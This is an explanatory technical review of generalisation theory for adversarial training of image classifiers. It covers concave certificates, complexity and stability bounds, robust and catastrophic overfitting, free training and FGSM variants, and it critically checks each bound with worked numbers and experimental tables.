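The usual upper bound on the worst-case risk is the training loss plus $\varepsilon\Lambda$, which assumes that the loss can keep rising at its steepest slope. Chu instead uses how much the loss actually grows. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest increase in loss at any training point when that point moves by at most $t$, and let $\mathcal C$ be the smallest concave function that is never below $\Delta$. The worst-case risk at order 1 is then at most the training loss plus $\mathcal C(\varepsilon)$.

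Suppose the adversary moves different pieces of mass by different distances $t$, with an average of at most $\varepsilon$. The loss on each piece rises by at most $\mathcal C(t)$. Since $\mathcal C$ is concave, the average rise is at most $\mathcal C$ of the average distance, which is at most $\mathcal C(\varepsilon)$. The loss doesn't need to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz. The same bound holds at every higher order, where Chu also gives a tighter one.

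For a single training point at $x=0$ and the truncated loss $\min(\tfrac12,\tfrac12x^2)$, a move of length $t$ raises the loss by $t^2/2$ up to $t=1$ and by $1/2$ after that. The smallest concave function above this curve rises in a straight line from 0 to $1/2$ at $t=1$, then stays flat. The steepest slope of the loss is 1, so the Lipschitz bound on the increase is $\varepsilon$.

| Increase in risk at order 1 | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=2$ |
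|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Concave certificate | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz bound | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The certificate is exact here. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adversary moves a tenth of the mass to $x=1$, where the loss is 1/2. The gradient estimate does not account for this attack because the loss has zero slope at $x=0$. With many training points, the certificate can be loose because $\Delta$ depends on the most sensitive one, so a single outlier can determine the result.

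For a neural network, computing $\Delta(t)$ means solving the inner maximisation at every radius. Chu replaces $\Delta(t)$ with an adversarial score, a concave function that bounds the growth from any starting point and can be computed layer by layer. For the truncated loss above, the score at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 0.095, only slightly better than the Lipschitz bound. Scores for sigmoid, tanh and normalisation layers level off as perturbations grow. Scores for linear layers, ReLUs and cross-entropy equal their Lipschitz bounds, so for a plain ReLU network the score is no better than the Lipschitz bound.

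Chu tested the score on a small tanh network that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 road junctions. The score was much tighter than the Lipschitz bound throughout training and fluctuated less than the gradient estimate. The network had only two inputs and 16 units per layer, so the test doesn't show how well the score would work for an image classifier.

### Complexity without width or depth

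Chu defines the concave complexity of a class as the largest value of $\mathcal C(\varepsilon)$ over all models in the class. If the true distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the sample, no model's true loss can exceed its training loss by more than this value. The bound has no separate factor for width or depth, but it relies on the covering argument, so $\varepsilon$ must again be of order $n^{-1/d}$.

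Chu illustrates the trade-off using the dimensions of GPT-3, a large language model, with $d=12{,}288$, and a billion samples. The factor $h\sqrt{l\log l}/\sqrt n$ from the network bound of Xiao and colleagues is 8.13, while $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.998. Since $n^{-1/d}$ is 1 for a single sample, a billion samples reduce it by only 0.2%. Both numbers leave out the product of the layers' norms.

A related theorem concerns how much an attack adds to Rademacher complexity. An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise each training loss only by a limited amount, so the complexity can't change by more than the largest average increase for any model in the class. For a network with ReLU activations and a loss of slope at most 1, this gives

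$$\big|\mathfrak R(\text{worst-case losses})-\mathfrak R(\text{ordinary losses})\big|\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\max_\theta\prod_j\|W_j\|$$

Chu concludes that the gap need not grow with depth, width or the diameter of the data. The formula has no explicit factor for any of these, but depth still affects the bound through the product of the layer norms, so five layers of norm 2 multiply it by 32.

The bound also has no factor of $1/\sqrt n$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, which doesn't shrink with more data, although Chu describes it as shrinking like $n^{-1/d}$. With a product of norms of 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the bound is 0.5 for any number of images. The standard generalisation bound includes twice the complexity, so this term becomes 1, which makes the result trivial for a loss between 0 and 1. For linear classifiers, Chu recovers the factor of $1/\sqrt n$ that Yin and Awasthi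 had already proved.

The data diameter drops out of the bound only if $\varepsilon$ is a fixed attack budget. If $\varepsilon$ is instead the distance between the sample and the true distribution, the bound still depends on the diameter through $\varepsilon$, since doubling every input doubles both.

Chu trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images against one-step attacks, with ten runs per setting. The gap between training and test accuracy didn't grow sharply in wider or deeper networks. It was larger for images with 196 pixels than for images with 3,136. Chu takes this as support for the theory, but $n^{-1/d}$ rises slightly between those sizes, from 0.965 to 0.998, so the theory gives no reason to expect a smaller gap for the larger images. The experiments also measure the gap for trained networks, and that gap can be small even if the complexity of the network class is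 large.

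## Does solving the inner problem only roughly change the generalisation gap?

Complexity-based bounds apply to every model in a class, including models that training would never produce. Stability bounds depend on the individual steps of training, so they can differ between an exact inner search and a rough one.

### Stability and the gap

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker bounded the ordinary gap through stability, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model. The same idea works under attack. Let $\theta$ be the model trained on a dataset and $\theta'$ the model trained on a copy with one example replaced. Training is uniformly stable with constant $\tau$ if, for every such pair of datasets and every example $z$,

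$$\mathbb E\big[h(\theta,z)-h(\theta',z)\big]\le\tau$$

where $h$ is the worst-case loss and the average is over random choices in training.

The expected robust generalisation gap is then at most $\tau$. If a fresh example replaces the training example $z_i$, the model trained on the altered set does not depend on $z_i$, so its expected loss on $z_i$ equals its expected loss on new data. The original model's loss on $z_i$ is a training loss. Stability limits the expected difference between these two losses to $\tau$, and averaging this difference over all $n$ examples gives the expected gap.

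Hardt, Recht and Singer worked out this constant in 2016 for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a convex, smooth loss. They compared training runs on the two datasets, taking the examples one at a time and in the same order. Only about one step in $n$ uses the replaced example. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the weights, that step adds at most $2\alpha L$ to the distance between the two weight vectors, where $\alpha$ is the step size. All other steps use the same example in both runs and, if $\alpha$ is small enough, don't increase the distance. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\alpha LT/n$, so the generalisation gap is at most $2\alpha L^2T/n$.

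### What the attack adds

This argument needs the loss gradient to change continuously with the weights. Under attack, the gradient may not do so, because the worst perturbation can jump. For example, suppose a model has score $\theta x$ and an attacker can move an input of 0, with label $+1$, by 1. The attacker moves the input to $-1$ when $\theta$ is slightly positive and to $+1$ when $\theta$ is slightly negative. The worst-case logistic loss is therefore $\log(1+e^{|\theta|})$, whose slope jumps from $-1/2$ to $1/2$ at $\theta=0$, although the ordinary logistic loss is smooth.

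Two runs on opposite sides of such a kink can move apart even when they use the same example. If their weights are 0.001 and −0.001 and the step size is 0.1, one step moves the weights to about −0.049 and 0.049.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, limit the size of these jumps. Let $L_z$ be the Lipschitz constant of the weight gradient with respect to the input. The worst inputs for the two runs are both within $\varepsilon$ of the same original, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. This adds at most $\eta=2L_z\varepsilon$ to the difference between the gradients. The runs can therefore move apart by an extra $\alpha\eta$ at every step, not just at one step in $n$. For a worst-case loss that is convex in the weights, the expected gap is at most

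$$L\eta\,\alpha T+\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, $\eta$ does too, leaving only the ordinary bound. Xing, Song and Cheng derived an earlier bound by treating the worst-case loss as an arbitrary non-smooth function. Their bound doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so it stays large even when there is no attack.

More data doesn't reduce the first term. Suppose $L$ and $L_z$ are 1, the ℓ2 budget is 0.5, and training takes 78,000 steps of size 0.01 on 50,000 images. The first term is then 780 and the second is 0.03. A bound this large is useful only for showing how the gap might change with the budget and the length of training.

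Xiao and colleagues also construct a convex loss for which the expected distance between the two weight vectors is at least of order

$$\eta\,\alpha\sqrt T+\frac{L\alpha T}{n}$$

This has the same dependence on $\eta$ as the upper bound, but the attack term grows with $\sqrt T$ rather than $T$. It also concerns the distance between weights, and that distance need not produce a gap in the loss. In the one-weight example, the upper bound is too large because the next step brings the two runs almost back together.

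Without convexity, a similar bound holds for step sizes that shrink as $1/t$. If the loss is strongly convex, its curvature brings the runs closer together and the bound stops growing with $T$. The attack's contribution to the bound still doesn't shrink with $n$.

### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect, known as robust overfitting, in 2020.

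Xiao and colleagues explain it as a trade-off. More steps bring the weights closer to the minimum of the training loss, but they also raise the bound on the gap. If the starting weights are a distance $D$ from the best ones, the sum of the two bounds is smallest at

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta+2L^2/n}}$$

When the attack term dominates, quadrupling the budget halves the best number of steps. Stopping early avoids the later decline, as does keeping the weights that did best on held-out images, which Gowal and colleagues did. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap without changing the bound on the training error.

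Experiments with a fixed learning rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN fit this explanation, since robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets. Results with the usual schedule fit it less well. That schedule makes 100 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.1, then 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001. The convex bound grows with the sum of the step sizes, so the first 100 passes account for 95% of it. But robust test accuracy began to fall only around the 100th pass, when the learning rate dropped to 0.01.

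### Updating perturbation and weights together

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, saves computation by using each backward pass twice. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients with respect to both the weights and the perturbation.
3. Take a descent step on the weights and an ascent step on the perturbation.
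4. After $m$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, go to the next batch.

The weights keep changing while the perturbation gets stronger, so the search never finishes for any one setting of the weights.

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, argue that this makes training more stable. The exact worst perturbation can jump when the weights change slightly, but a few gradient steps from the same starting point give similar perturbations for similar weights. For weight steps that shrink over time, in proportion to a constant $c$, they bound the robust gap by

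$$\text{exact search: } O\Big(\big(T/n\big)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}}\Big),\qquad \text{free training: } O\Big(\tfrac1n\,T^{\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda'+1}}\Big)$$

where $\lambda=\beta c$ and $\beta$ is the smoothness constant of the loss in weights and perturbation together. If $T$ grows in proportion to $n$, the first bound stays constant and the second goes to zero.

It may do so extremely slowly, however. If $a$ is the length of an attack step and $\kappa$ the smallest gradient norm during training, then

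$$\lambda'=\beta c\Big(1+\frac{\beta c}{m}+\frac{a\beta}{\kappa}\Big)^{m-1}$$

Cheng and colleagues measured gradient norms and reported a lower limit of order 0.001. With $\kappa=0.001$, $\beta=c=1$, $m=4$ and $a=0.5$, $\lambda'$ is about 126 million. The bound falls as $n^{-1/(\lambda'+1)}$, so a million times as much data leaves it practically unchanged. Comparing two upper bounds also can't prove that one method has the smaller gap.

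Xiao and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that models trained with weaker attacks generalise worse. They count an inexact attack as extra error in the perturbation, which can make the attack term in their bound up to three times larger. They don't use the fact that gradient steps vary continuously with the weights.

The experiments support Cheng and colleagues on the generalisation gap. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 in ℓ2.

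| Training method | ℓ∞ train | ℓ∞ test | ℓ∞ gap | ℓ2 train | ℓ2 test | ℓ2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 34.4 |
| One-step attack | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 89.7 | 59.7 | 30.0 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 | 89.5 | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 86.4 | 66.0 | 20.4 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 | 74.3 | 65.4 | 8.9 |
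| Free, $m=10$ | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 6.9 |

Free training also did better than PGD training against the Square attack and perturbations transferred from another robust network, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain its results. But PGD training had overfitted after 200 passes, and stopping it at its best point would have made a stronger baseline. Mianjy and Arora reached 48.94% with ordinary PGD training at the same ℓ∞ budget, slightly above every ℓ∞ result in the table, though their set-up was different.

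### The sign function in the attack

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, trace much of the instability to PGD's use of the sign of the gradient. They measure an attack's expansiveness, which is how far the perturbed image can move relative to a change in the weights. Taking the sign makes expansiveness very large, because a change in the gradient at one pixel from −0.000001 to 0.000001 completely reverses the attack step there.

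When the attack used in evaluation has bounded expansiveness, Tian and Mao's bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as $1/n$ for a fixed number of updates, whereas the bound of Xiao and colleagues has a term that remains even with unlimited data. Without convexity, however, Tian and Mao's bound roughly doubles or more with every update. Even if the perturbation doesn't depend on the weights and all other constants are 1, the bound for 50,000 images exceeds 1 by $T=14$. When the evaluation uses sign-based PGD, the bound tends to a constant rather than zero as the amount of data grows. Tian and Mao acknowledge that upper bounds may be inadequate to explain poor generalisation.

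Their experiments are stronger evidence. They replaced the sign of each gradient entry $g$ with $\tanh(\gamma g)$, a smooth function that approaches the sign as $\gamma$ grows. On CIFAR-10, smaller values of $\gamma$ narrowed the gap and improved accuracy on clean test images. At $\gamma=10$, robust overfitting under the training attack disappeared. But these networks were still vulnerable to sign-based PGD, even on their own training images. The sign function makes PGD less stable but better at finding damaging perturbations, so smoothing it narrows the gap but also reduces robustness.

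### What the data contribute

Uniform stability is defined for the worst possible dataset, whereas *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) averages over datasets. For convex losses, its bound depends on how much the gradients vary between examples and on how far the robust risk at the starting weights is above the minimum. For non-convex losses, it also depends on the loss's curvature at the starting weights.

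In the convex case, these quantities affect only terms that already shrink as $1/n$. The term $L\eta\alpha T$ is unchanged, so a better starting point can't remove it. The most detailed bounds also cover only one pass over the data, whereas robust overfitting appears after many passes.

### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

The roughest search takes a single step, as in FGSM. Cheng and colleagues' bound for one-step training has the same form as their bound for free training, but it doesn't account for catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. A single step tests the loss at only one point within the budget, and training can lower the loss there while leaving it high elsewhere.

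*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* proposes that the collapse happens when a few pixels dominate the gradient $g$. The participation ratio measures roughly how many coordinates matter:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\Big(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\Big)^2$$

The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}/d}$, where PR is the gradient's participation ratio and $d$ is the number of input values. If 30 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values share almost all the gradient equally, the angle is about 84 degrees. FGSM still changes every value by the full budget, so most of its step goes in directions that barely affect the loss to first order. In the experiments, the participation ratio fell sharply as robustness collapsed. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that concentrated gradients cause the collapse.

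The paper's remedy changes the shape of the step:

$$\delta_j=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\Big(\frac{|g_j|}{\|g\|_{p^*}}\Big)^{p^*-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1$$

At $p=\infty$ this is FGSM, and at $p=2$ it is the gradient scaled to length $\varepsilon$. For $p$ between these values, pixels with small gradients move less. No fixed $p$ worked everywhere. On CIFAR-10, values well above 32 eventually led to collapse, while $p=2$ and $p=4$ avoided it but gave much less robustness. The adaptive method therefore chooses $p$ separately for each image, lowering it when the gradient is more concentrated, and needs no extra backward passes.

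The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. RS-FGSM and N-FGSM add random noise before the gradient step.

| Training attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | Clean, trained at 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21 | 25.86 | 0.08 | 48.55 |
| RS-FGSM | 36.86 | 25.12 | 16.49 | 47.67 |
| N-FGSM | 38.07 | 26.28 | 17.12 | 47.70 |
| Adaptive $p$ | 37.94 | 28.35 | 19.79 | 48.61 |

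The collapsed FGSM network has normal clean accuracy, so only a multi-step attack reveals the failure. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper, and some of the smaller differences may be due to the experimental set-up.

In a separate CIFAR-10 benchmark, the adaptive method took 2% more computation than FGSM training and reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, within half a percentage point of the best one-step methods. That result required a noisy start and an extra consistency term, although the method is promoted mainly for working without noise or regularisation. Training never collapsed in runs of 200 passes, but gradual robust overfitting remained.

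### Does a smaller gap mean higher robust accuracy?

The gap can shrink because accuracy on the training images falls, which partly explains the 29-point reduction from the 2020 and 2021 training methods. In the ℓ∞ results of Cheng and colleagues, replacing PGD training with free training at $m=8$ cut the gap by 44 points, 39.5 from lower training accuracy and 4.5 from higher test accuracy. At $m=2$ the gap is also small, but test accuracy is 15.5 points lower than with PGD training. Under ℓ2 attacks, the network with the smallest gap also has lower test accuracy than the PGD-trained one.

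Wang and colleagues poisoned both the training and test images of CIFAR-100 with small changes designed to make adversarial training fail. Stronger poisoning narrowed the robust generalisation gap but also lowered robust test accuracy. In the extreme case, a network that fails on every attacked training and test image has no gap. A rough search may still be worth using because it saves computation, but the way to judge it is by the trained network's accuracy on held-out images under a strong multi-step attack.
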